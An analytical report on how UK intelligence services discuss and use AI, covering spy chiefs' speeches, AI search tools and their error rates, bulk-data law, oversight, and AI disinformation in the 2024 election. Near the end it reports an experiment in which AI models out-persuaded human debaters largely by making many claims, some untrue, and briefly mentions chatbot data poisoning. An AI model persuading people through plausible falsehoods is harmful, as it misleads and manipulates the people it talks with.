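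People who study the problem disagree about how bad it is. Fraser Sampson, in *Exposed will AI biometrics leave spies out in the cold*, calls it "a fatal threat to the traditional tradecraft of asset-handling", partly because people's own devices now record everyone around them. He is Britain's former biometrics commissioner and a non-executive director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company. An academic paper by Cunliffe is less drastic. It compares street surveillance in Russia and China today with the "denied areas" of the Cold War, countries where constant watching made it extremely hard to meet agents. Western intelligence still managed to meet agents in such countries, including Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom it met in Moscow in 1961 and 1962, before the KGB caught him.

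The systems also have gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* reports that the European Union's new border scheme, which records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU, suffered from delays, glitches and badly trained staff during its rollout. An officer might get through undetected when the system is failing, but it would be reckless to plan on that. MI6 could instead send people under their real names with real jobs, or wait to meet an agent until they travel to a safer country, but these methods would limit whom it can reach and how often.

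British intelligence gains from the same transparency when its opponents travel. Younger said that bulk data and modern analytics helped embarrass the GRU, Russian military intelligence, after its 2018 attack in Salisbury. But China probably has the larger advantage at home. Moore told his Vanderbilt audience that the combination of gait recognition, iris recognition and phone tracking there was "astonishing", according to the university's student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (*Institute of National Security and Dialogue Vanderbilt host former MI6 chief*, 2026). Burns said in 2024, in a claim outsiders cannot check, that the CIA could handle smart cities and the use of biometric data against its officers while remaining "a very successful human intelligence service".

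### Metreweli on human agency

Metreweli inherited this problem with more technical experience than her predecessors. She had studied anthropology, and later psychology and AI, and had recruited agents in hostile territory before she ran Q section. Her first speech as Chief, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, was about human agency, meaning people's ability to make choices and act on them. She said MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills", much as Moore had. She relied less than he did on the idea that machines cannot reach some secrets. She emphasised judgement and responsibility, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow".

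That sentence makes more sense as a claim about who should make decisions and answer for the results than as a description of the world. The description is doubtful because AI agents already choose their own steps towards a goal, and McCallum had warned two months earlier about AI that might evade human control. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief read the sentence roughly as a claim about responsibility, writing that AI can find patterns but can't weigh moral tradeoffs or take responsibility for consequences. People can still hand over decisions they ought to keep, and the same official recalled a growing temptation at the CIA to treat a tool's output as authoritative.

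Her examples of what listening can achieve came from her own career. Terrorists had told her how to defuse a bomb because they knew that more violence wouldn't help, and smugglers had told her where to find dangerous material because they worried about their children's future. In cases like these, people share what they know because someone gives them a reason to. The examples are good evidence for the value of agents but little evidence about whether AI could replace them, because they happened before anyone could have tried using AI instead.

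Metreweli also wanted officers to become as comfortable with lines of code as with human sources, and as fluent in the programming language Python as in foreign languages. Some of the press led with this part of the speech. *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli tells agents to take a quantum* (Harding, 2025), for example, opened with the need for officers to "master technology". The practical reason for the demand is safety. Metreweli said that every digital trace and algorithmic decision has implications for the lives of officers and agents. An officer who doesn't understand what others can learn from a phone could expose an agent without making any mistake that an older colleague would recognise. Taken literally, though, the demand would be excessive for someone whose main job is to win over a frightened official.

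Corera thinks this change will be uncomfortable. He writes in Engelsberg Ideas that MI6's staff used to take pride in their people skills and feel they could leave technical matters to GCHQ or their own technology branch. Data now lets officers profile and even contact potential agents remotely, he says, so they have less need to meet them at cocktail parties. But running an agent still almost always means meeting them in person. Surveillance makes that hard, so he thinks officers now need technical skills as well for work that once took only people skills.

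The most distinctive part of Metreweli's speech was about technology companies. She said control over advanced technologies is passing "from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals", making power more diffuse and unpredictable. She also spoke of some algorithms becoming as powerful as states, and warned that highly personalised tools could become a new means of conflict and control. She named no company and gave no example, so it is unclear how far she meant this to apply to the makers of frontier AI.

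Metreweli's predecessor had described the shift mainly as a problem of how MI6 gets its technology. In 2021 he said that MI6 could not match the technology industry's scale and should seek its help, and in 2024 he recalled that many key technologies in the 1950s came from defence and government. Metreweli treated the shift as a change in the world that MI6 has to understand. If companies make the most important decisions about AI, a service that mostly studies governments and terrorist groups could miss them. She didn't say that MI6 should gather intelligence on companies, and recruiting agents inside an allied country's AI firm would be an extraordinary step.

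### Why MI6 would say this anyway

Published reactions to these speeches were mostly friendly, and many came from people close to the profession. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who had worked with Metreweli, praised her at length. A week after Moore's 2021 speech, the Soufan Center agreed that the need for human intelligence "never wanes" even as the risks change. RUSI's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021), a commentary on the same speech, welcomed the agencies having a public voice, but it treated such speeches as efforts to promote the agencies' work and said they did not always get the right message across. Fair Observer's *New spymasters piece is too optimistic about a foul situation* (2024) complained that Burns and Moore had left out the failures that damaged America's reputation, but this criticism concerned foreign policy, not AI.

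MI6's main work is running agents, so it has an obvious interest in concluding that agents will matter more. Its budget depends on ministers believing this, and so does its ability to attract recruits who could earn more at a technology company. The speeches also addressed potential agents. In Prague, Moore invited Russians appalled by the war to "join hands with us", and in Istanbul he gave them a portal to use. Anyone considering that offer needs to hear that their information is worth the risk and that MI6 can keep them safe, so a Chief would be unlikely to explain in detail in the same speech how cameras catch spies.

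For the same reason, the admissions in these speeches deserve more weight than the reassurances. Younger did nothing for recruitment by calling the data age potentially existential for MI6's old methods, and Moore weakened his own case by saying that machines may come to predict people better than people do. At the time of Moore's first speech, the BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* reported that biometric data and facial recognition had made it far harder for officers to assume false identities in hostile countries without being exposed. None of the speeches gives a figure for how many agents MI6 has lost, or failed to recruit, because of this difficulty.

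## The services' public case for using AI themselves

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ all say they use AI for work such as searching the material they collect, mainly because they hold far more data than their staff could read. Software that matches faces at a foreign border can also do this kind of searching. The services have described only a few uses, often in a single sentence.

### What each service says it does

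McCallum gave two examples of how MI5 uses AI in his October 2025 threat update. His teams run automated searches of images they have collected "to instantly spot the one with a gun in it", according to the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber. They also search large volumes of messages between suspects for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot. It is unclear whether that phrase came from a real case. He said these tools made MI5 more effective and efficient, but gave no figures. In the same speech he said MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year, but he did not say that AI had helped find any of them.

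*Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) had already described how MI5 could build a gun search like the one in McCallum's example. Analysts label pictures by hand, a model learns from the labels to recognise firearms, and the analysts can then spend more of their time on the images it picks out. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, was advising the government on changes to surveillance law, and his small team spent long periods inside all three services. His account makes McCallum's example more believable, although on this point he was passing on what MI5 had told him.

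GCHQ has written at much greater length. *Pioneering a New National Security*, its February 2021 paper on AI ethics, suggests that AI could trace the payments behind human trafficking, identify grooming in chat rooms, spot malicious software from unusual network activity, and detect fake videos. These examples describe what AI "could" do, so they are better evidence of what GCHQ hoped to do than of what it was doing.

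Anderson describes one GCHQ tool that definitely existed by 2023. GCHQ researchers used large datasets to train a model that searches documents for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time. Models like this usually turn text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An analyst who can't read Farsi, for example, can search in English, find Farsi documents that look relevant, and pass them to a linguist.

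MI6 has said the least about particular systems. In 2024 Burns and Moore named tasks such as summarising material and looking for weaknesses in the services' own operations, but they did so in a joint article about the CIA and MI6, so readers can't tell which service does what. Anderson adds that MI6 was using automated tools to help officers find legally sensitive information in a dataset before they asked for permission to keep it.

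Much of the services' use of AI predates ChatGPT. In July 2023 Anderson told the Lords that the services had for many years used machine learning to translate languages, process audio and convert images to text, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). GCHQ's paper also predates ChatGPT. It says that AI can tackle only narrow problems with human support, and it treats computers with general intelligence as science fiction. Its promises to keep people in charge therefore concern tools that sort and flag material, which are easier to supervise than AI agents.

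GCHQ has had outside help with the technology and ethics of AI. It supported the creation of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, in 2015 and became one of its strategic partners. The two have worked on a research plan for using AI in cyber defence, and GCHQ based its approach to ethics on the institute's 2019 guide for the public sector. GCHQ also funded an independent review of AI and national security by RUSI, published in 2020, and cites it in support of its approach. Some of the outside support for GCHQ's position therefore comes from bodies it has financial ties to, though this doesn't make their findings wrong.

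### How a search for a gun works

To build a detector of the kind Anderson describes, developers train a model to distinguish pictures that people have labelled as containing a gun from those labelled as not containing one. They then test it on labelled pictures that were not used in training. The model scores each new image by how strongly it resembles the gun pictures. The service chooses a threshold, and an analyst looks at every image that scores above it.

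Suppose, with invented numbers, that MI5 has a million images and 100 of them show a gun. At one threshold the model finds 95% of the gun images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At a higher threshold it finds 80% of the gun images and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others.

| Invented example | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gun pictures found | 95 | 80 |
| Gun pictures missed | 5 | 20 |
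| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| Share of flagged pictures that show a gun | 0.9% | 14% |

At the lower threshold, more than 99% of the flagged pictures are false alarms, because guns are so rare in the collection. The model wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless pictures, which is about a hundred times the number of gun pictures. It still classifies 99% of the images correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, so a single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a search for something rare.

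The tool would still be useful. If an analyst needs ten seconds per picture, checking everything the model flags takes about 28 hours, compared with almost 2,800 hours for the full million. But it would produce a long list that includes most of the pictures with guns, rather than "instantly spot the one with a gun", in McCallum's words.

The same model could be a sensible aid in an investigation and close to useless for scanning everybody's messages, because the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common messages about plots are. McCallum spoke of messages "between suspects", which are presumably more likely to be about a plot than the general population's. At the lower threshold's error rates, about one flag in twelve is correct if one message in 1,000 is about a plot, but only about one flag in 10,500 is correct if one message in a million is.

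GCHQ said in 2021 that AI was not yet sophisticated enough to make independent decisions based on its predictions about people's behaviour. A false alarm about a person could lead to an investigation, whereas one about a picture wastes only a few seconds. GCHQ expected to use "augmented intelligence", in which software collects and flags material and a human analyst decides what to do about it. Cyber defence was an exception, because a firewall that needs human approval may act too late.

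Human review has limits. Analysts don't see the five guns that the model missed, and after dismissing a hundred false alarms they may dismiss the next picture too quickly. Models can also get worse over time. GCHQ gave the example of a system for spotting malicious software, which becomes less effective as that software changes unless somebody updates the system.

### Evidence that the tools help

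The best published evidence supports having large personal datasets, but it is only weak evidence for using AI on them. For a 2016 review, Anderson's team checked the full details behind fifteen redacted case studies of how the services used such datasets, for instance to identify suspects or potential agents. He concluded that the datasets were of "great utility". But the searches he saw then were relatively straightforward, and the services described themselves as catching up with the commercial sector.

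The evidence for the AI tools themselves is weaker. Anderson wrote in 2023 that GCHQ's language model "significantly speeds up" the search for relevant foreign-language intelligence, but gave no measurement of the time saved. The claim is plausible, since commercial translation and speech-to-text tools plainly save time. The only evidence that AI makes MI5's core work more effective is McCallum's word, and the benefits that Burns and Moore described also rest on their word alone. None of them compared investigations that used AI with similar ones that didn't.

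### Why the services wanted easier access to data

A model needs many examples to learn from, and these often include information about people. In law, such information may form a *bulk personal dataset*. This is a set of information that a service keeps electronically for analysis and that covers many individuals, most of whom are of no interest to the services and unlikely to become so. Passport records and telephone directories can qualify. According to Anderson, British intelligence has relied on such datasets for more than a century, but the practice was not public until Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee revealed it in March 2015.

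Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a service usually needs a warrant to keep or examine one of these datasets. A Secretary of State must authorise the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve it. This "double lock" applied even to data that anyone could download.

The services told Anderson that the rules were holding back their work on AI. Developers improve a model by trial and error, so they may want to swap training datasets several times. Before each warrant, staff had to check the data for protected information, often by hand, which is very hard when the data contains text from billions of web pages. Companies working with the services could use the same data freely. Some data scientists were baffled that getting permission to use standard training data took months, and the services said this made it harder to recruit and keep them.

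Anderson found a good deal of support for these complaints. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of more than three months to add a new warrant, from identifying the need to getting a judge's approval. Operational teams also showed him cases of delay, most strikingly at MI6. But the law was not the only cause, and MI5 hoped to halve the time through simpler administration, without new legislation.

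The services proposed lighter rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers, podcasts and company registers. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of the datasets they already held would qualify, and GCHQ estimated closer to 8% of its own. The services originally wanted to approve these datasets themselves. Anderson supported the lighter rules on condition that a judge approved the classification in advance, because the services would always have an interest in putting a dataset in the less regulated category.

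Parliament created the lighter regime in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, and that part of the Act came into force on 14 October 2024. To decide whether a dataset qualifies, a service must consider all the circumstances, including the nature of the data, whether people made it public or agreed to its publication, and how widely known it is. The head of the service, or an official acting for them, can then authorise the service to keep and examine the data for 12 months if this is necessary and proportionate.

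A Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve the decision first, but in an urgent case the Commissioner can decide up to three working days later. A dataset needs no separate approval if it belongs to a category that a Commissioner has already approved. The Act lets a service define a category partly by how it will use the data, so the service could presumably get one approval for many similar datasets it wants to train models on.

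This gives the services more freedom than Anderson recommended. He wanted a Secretary of State to authorise each category before a judge approved it. Under the Act, the head of the service authorises it instead. The Secretary of State approves the arrangements for storing the data, receives an annual report from each service, and reports on the categories to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The judge reviews whether the data meets the privacy test, but not whether the service needs it.

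The new rules also apply well beyond AI. Anderson pointed out that training a model uses the structure of the whole dataset and doesn't involve looking up individuals, which is a fair reason to think it intrudes less than an ordinary search. But the section that created the regime doesn't mention AI or limit the services to training. The *Policy background* to the Act describes its aim as "more effective and efficient use" of such data in general. An argument partly about training models has therefore also helped to relax the rules for looking people up.

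The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 tightened the law in one respect, by setting rules for when a service examines datasets held by another organisation, sometimes paying for access. The 2016 Act's rules on bulk datasets had not covered these, although the surveillance inspectorate had recommended in 2019 that the government consider bringing them under the inspectorate's oversight.

### Who inspects the services' AI

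That inspectorate is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), where the Judicial Commissioners also work. It inspects about 600 public authorities, including the services. GCHQ says it assesses whether an intrusion into privacy is necessary and proportionate both when it trains a model on operational data and when it uses the model. It says IPCO can audit these assessments.

In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, called the growing use of AI by public authorities a new challenge. During 2024 his office defined its "Scope of Interest in AI" and drew up a framework that inspectors now use to identify cases within their remit. This oversight is at an early stage, since inspectors have to know which systems they are responsible for before they can judge how well those systems work.

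IPCO's budget also fell by about 4% in 2025/26, to £15.31 million, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. In August 2026, the newest report on the page of IPCO's *Annual Reports* was from December 2025 and covered 2024, so IPCO had not yet published its annual report on the year in which McCallum described the gun search.

The Commissioner can get technical advice from a small panel of academics, former spies and other experts. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reported that the panel had six members and was chaired by Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist whose research includes AI. Six people can't examine every model that three intelligence services use, so they presumably have to concentrate on the most intrusive or unfamiliar ones.

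Parliament's oversight is broader. The Intelligence and Security Committee's remit covers the services' policies, spending, administration and operations, according to its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). But in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the Committee welcomed the first signs of action on what it called the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit.

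There is also a gap in what these bodies must approve by law. Warrants and authorisations for bulk datasets concern the data, but a service can build many different models from one dataset. Anderson suggested that the law may have to focus more on how the services use bulk data, including the AI techniques they apply to it. He also suggested that the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, might take a larger role because its staff know more about AI.

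### Privacy, bias and unpublished error rates

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any loosening of the rules. They told Anderson that the existing safeguards for bulk datasets were "wholly inadequate to provide even a basic protection of rights". Privacy International (2023) also rejected the argument that technology had overtaken the 2016 Act. Anderson's earlier report, written to inform the debate on that law, had discussed big data and machine learning at length, so Parliament could hardly claim to have been surprised by them.

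Anderson accepted that most of these trends had been predicted, but he thought the practical problems had become serious anyway. He has a point, because legislators can foresee that data will grow and still write a procedure that turns out to be slow. He also argued that the change was minor, since it affected only the least private data and still left the services under tighter rules than other users of the same material. But Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* said that the draft codes under the 2024 Act left too much room for arbitrary decisions and risked further breaches of the right to privacy.

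An article on about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness in publishing its ethics paper but objected that the paper's ethical approach was vague, when it should have been concrete and based on human rights. The criticism is a little harsh on the passages about privacy, which commit GCHQ to legal tests of necessity and proportionality. It is fairer to the passages about values such as fairness and empowerment, which an outsider would struggle to hold GCHQ to. GCHQ planned a more detailed code of practice for its developers, but as an internal policy. Anderson, who was impressed by the services' work on AI ethics, hoped they would publish more of it.

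Software can discard irrelevant material before a person sees it, which some people argue protects privacy. In the invented gun search, analysts at the lower threshold look at about 10,000 pictures and never see the other 990,000. But the software still processes all one million, and a service that can search easily has more reason to collect. People may also disagree about whether a machine reading their messages is as intrusive as an officer reading them. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security has studied public attitudes to this question, and Leveson chaired a panel discussion of its findings, according to IPCO (2025).

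Bias is harder for the services to answer in public. GCHQ acknowledged in its paper that some speech and facial recognition software fails for large parts of society, often because its developers trained it on unrepresentative data. If a speaker-identification system confuses people with a particular accent, analysts will get more false alarms about them. GCHQ said it would scrutinise its models' outputs for discrimination and recruit more diverse teams. The services also cite bias as a reason for easier access to data, because a wider range of examples can make a model fairer, but that access may strengthen the privacy objection.

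Outsiders can't judge how large the problem is, because neither GCHQ's paper nor McCallum's speech contains an error rate. GCHQ presumably has such figures, because it said in 2021 that its testing must show a method is valid and reliable, and that analysts without technical training should be able to understand a system's margins of error. The services have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a list of the guns that MI5's detector tends to miss would help people hide them. An average false-alarm rate would reveal much less, and IPCO could publish one for a whole class of tools without naming the service that uses them.

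## Warnings about AI and the 2024 general election

Outsiders can check the services' warnings about elections more easily than their claims about their own AI tools, because campaigns are public. In October and November 2023, with a general election due by January 2025, McCallum and the NCSC warned that AI would make it easier to deceive people. By the time Britain voted on 4 July 2024, people had used AI to make fake recordings, pictures and news articles about British politics. Researchers found no conclusive evidence that these affected the result.

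### What the warnings predicted

During a visit to Stanford in October 2023, McCallum said deepfakes could cause "all kinds of confusion and dissension and chaos in our societies", according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit*. Deepfakes are recordings or images made or altered with AI to misrepresent a person or event. McCallum added that the technology had become much more sophisticated, so people outside hostile intelligence services might also use it to influence public opinion.

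Some newspapers made McCallum's warning more specific than it was. Knowles (2023), in *Enemies could use deepfake videos to cause election chaos*, applied it to the coming general election, and City AM's *MI5 warns of threats from Russia and China in general election* later described it as a warning about hostile states. McCallum may have been answering a question about the election, but in the quoted remarks he referred to a much wider group than hostile states and didn't predict that anyone would change a result.

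The NCSC was more precise in its annual review of 14 November 2023. The law firm Akin quotes three forecasts from it in *UK's Cybersecurity Centre says AI Poses a "Significant Area of Risk"* (2023):

- Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would "almost certainly be used to generate fabricated content".
- "Hyper-realistic bots", meaning automated accounts that pass for people, would make disinformation easier to spread.
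- Deepfake campaigns would "likely become more advanced".

If the NCSC was using these words as intelligence analysts do, it gave the first forecast a probability of at least 95% and the last one 55% to 75%. It gave no probability for the forecast about bots. All three concern the amount of false material, how easily it would spread and how good it would look. None is a forecast that AI would change who won. The NCSC was also fairly relaxed about the count, because Britain's pencil-and-paper voting is hard for hackers to disrupt, as SecurityWeek reported.

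Fake recordings of British politicians were circulating by then. During the Labour conference in October 2023, a Twitter user called "El Borto" posted AI-generated audio in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad. It received well over a million views, according to UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'*.

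In a second fake recording, Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, appeared to disparage the Armistice Day parades. Khan said it almost caused "serious disorder". UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't* places the clip in the London election of May 2024, but it must be older. *Deepfake Defences*, a paper by the communications regulator Ofcom, links it to the 2023 parades, and TechInformed's *NCSC review issues AI warning ahead of UK election* says it came before the NCSC's warning. The NCSC was therefore partly predicting more of something that had already begun.

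In 2024, warnings also came from outside the intelligence services. Parliament's science office issued urgent guidance on deepfakes of well-known politicians, and a committee of MPs and peers told the Prime Minister to prepare for interference by China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to City AM. In May, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reported signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, as TechInformed noted. The centre's director, Alexander Babuta, warned against overplaying the danger. He said in The Independent that there was no clear evidence of AI changing an election result anywhere in the world.

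### Preparations for the vote

Ministers created the Defending Democracy Taskforce, the main government body for this work, in November 2022, almost a year before McCallum spoke at Stanford. The security minister chaired the taskforce, which brought together government departments, the intelligence services and the police to protect elections and politicians from all kinds of foreign interference, including intimidation and hacking.

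In 2023 the NCSC also started an opt-in service that alerts people at high risk to malicious activity on their personal devices or accounts. This can stop a hacker from stealing a candidate's emails, but not someone from making a video of the candidate out of public footage, since that doesn't require breaking into anything.

Protection against deepfakes themselves was weaker. Sam Stockwell, who led the CETaS election studies, told The Independent a few weeks before the vote that there was "no clear guidance" on preventing the use of AI to mislead voters. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, which Stockwell prepared for a committee of MPs in January 2025, lists the legal gaps. Online campaign material had to carry an imprint identifying it as election material, but campaigners didn't have to disclose that they had edited it, with AI or otherwise. It was also unclear whether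 Ofcom and the Electoral Commission had the powers and resources to deal with a serious case.

### What happened in the campaign

CETaS followed the elections in Britain and France and to the European Parliament through June and July 2024. It found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the other two elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). For Britain, the researchers relied on open sources such as press investigations, which is a reasonable way to find fakes that many people noticed. It would miss fakes that spread in private WhatsApp groups and any that were too convincing for anyone to spot.

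Stockwell told MPs that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected results in 2024, which leaves room for an effect that nobody could measure. The IET report opens with a stronger version of this finding, that the falsehoods "did not meaningfully impact" the results.

Most of the viral fakes came from members of the public. Stockwell wrote in Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024) that many of the people responsible claimed to be joking or "trolling", while others may have wanted to help their party. Feeney's *Facing Fakes* describes two fake videos. One made Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician, appear to call his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman" on a BBC politics programme. The other made Luke Akehurst, Labour's candidate in North Durham, appear to mock his constituents in crude language. The BBC traced the Streeting video to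 a "smear network" of accounts on X.

Fake adverts may have reached more people than some of these clips. In January 2024, months before the campaign, the communications company Fenimore Harper found more than 100 video adverts on Facebook that impersonated Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister. They may have reached as many as 400,000 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024). UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* also found deepfakes of Sunak and Starmer in Facebook's advert library during the campaign, but judged them poor.

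Networks linked to the Russian government put xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters. A separate operation known as CopyCop, which had strong connections to a Russian-affiliated network, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken support for military aid to Ukraine. Many of the articles still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, so they were obviously fake and attracted little attention. Some got more attention after Russian media influencers shared them with tens of thousands of people. Open Forum also reports that bot accounts, some possibly linked to Russia, stirred up arguments about immigration. Most of these accounts used the older method of flooding posts with fake comments, and little of their content was AI-generated.

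The NCSC correctly predicted that people would use language models to fabricate content. Its forecast about bots was less accurate, because the bots researchers found were mostly of a familiar kind. Whether deepfake campaigns became "more advanced" depends on the examples one picks.

AI fakes harmed some people even if they did not affect the result. The targets of viral fakes suffered spikes in online harassment. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said it left them distressed. Stockwell warned that this could discourage women from standing for election.

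### Why the effect was so small

One explanation is that people had overestimated the threat. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that it is hard to persuade large numbers of people, that the intended audience is hard to reach, and that money, culture and personal circumstances shape votes more than AI content does. The British evidence fits this quite well. Stockwell gave two reasons for the limited effect. AI fakes were few compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them often agreed with the message already. For example, someone who enjoyed hearing a fake Starmer swear at an aide because they disliked him was probably not going to vote for him anyway.

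In the American election later in 2024, CETaS found "far higher" though still moderate volumes of viral AI disinformation, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reported no measurable effect on that result either, although CETaS again had trouble measuring one.

Another explanation is that defences worked. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) describe deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing leader and a fake Joe Biden who urged Americans not to vote, both of which people quickly uncovered. In Britain, fact-checkers used AI to decide which of the candidates' claims to check first, and journalists exposed the network behind the Streeting video. But the fake Starmer audio passed a million views, and CopyCop failed largely because its operators were careless.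 The warnings might also have deterred someone, but outsiders cannot tell.

The fakes may also have changed some votes, but too few for anyone to detect. If, to use invented numbers, 500,000 voters heard a fake recording and one in a hundred switched party, that would be 5,000 votes, or about eight in each of the UK's 650 constituencies. A national poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so it could not detect a change that small. Those 5,000 votes would matter much more if they were all in one constituency, which is why a clip like the Akehurst one may be more dangerous than the size of its audience suggests. Stockwell thought local contests were at higher risk because fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates.

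Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Records from X and Facebook would show how many separate people saw each fake, how quickly it spread before and after it was exposed, and what the companies removed. The case for the defences would be much stronger if the companies had deleted hundreds of fakes within minutes, but if hardly anybody had tried to post any, the threat was smaller than people feared. To find small effects, researchers could survey the same voters before and after a fake appeared and match their answers to what they had seen. Stockwell has called for social media companies to give trusted researchers access to this kind of data. The intelligence services may also hold relevant evidence, such as intercepted messages in which a foreign agency drops a planned operation and explains why.

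The evidence so far best fits the view that the AI threat to Britain's 2024 general election was overestimated. Sixteen viral items are few for a national campaign, and there is little sign that defences kept the number down. Headlines about chaos exaggerated the threat more than the NCSC did, as its forecasts were modest. AI may still have had small effects.

### Whether the warnings did harm

Warnings about fakes can make people doubt what is true. A voter who has often heard that any recording may be fake has a reason to dismiss a real one, and a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. Before the vote, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2024) was worried about public unease over the legitimacy of an election influenced by AI.

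In the clearest British case, people online decided that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, did not exist because his profile picture looked as if it had been edited with AI. He was real, and he received abuse as the rumour spread. Stockwell blamed "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating conditions in which such theories thrive. The suspicion had some basis, because a few candidates with little chance of winning did use AI-generated pictures of themselves. A post attributed one London Reform candidate's AI image to a lack of photographers.

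In a Turing Institute survey, only about 6% of people remembered seeing a political deepfake, but over 90% were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate public opinion. *The AI election that wasn't* takes this gap as a sign that hype about AI did more damage than AI itself. The figures don't quite show that, because people can sensibly worry about things they haven't seen, and some of the other 94% may have seen a deepfake without realising it. The survey also can't show how much of the concern came from officials and how much from films or newspapers.

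Stockwell quotes Babuta as saying that fake content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy". That claim is hard to measure and may be too strong. Still, it gives officials a reason to say how likely a threat is and whom it might affect, as the NCSC partly did, because a warning about "chaos" leaves voters with only general suspicion to act on.

### Elections and AI persuasion since 2024

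McCallum spoke more firmly in his October 2025 threat update: "State actors exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks." He presented this as already happening but gave no example. "Manipulate" could mean that states try to sway voters or that they succeed. Operations like CopyCop support the first reading. McCallum described attempts by Russia-based figures to sow violence, chaos and division in Britain through online platforms as "largely unsuccessful", according to the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber.

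The methods had changed by then. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) found that people had used AI in that year's elections to try to reduce turnout and to make fakes that were harder to debunk. Others had planted false propaganda in the data that chatbots use, so that chatbots might repeat it to voters.

Experiments suggest that a chatbot can also change minds through ordinary argument, without faking a politician's words. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from Oxford and AISI, which also funded the work.

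In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. The software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to a non-political chat with an AI. They did not know whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the persuasion groups with the non-political group.

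The human side had every encouragement. It included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. It also included "selected laypeople", the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
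|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points afterwards. The lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to about 90 seconds a reply and cut its messages from almost 300 words to about 50, roughly what the debaters managed. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests the AI had won mainly by making more claims, though the slower version also seemed less empathetic and less enjoyable to talk to.

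Claims could persuade people without being true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner was making things up. A propagandist could presumably exploit this by telling a chatbot to produce plausible falsehoods quickly.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for the same charity.

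Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, usually about ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. The effect of a conversation the night before a vote would have less time to wear off, but the study has no measurements from the weeks in between.

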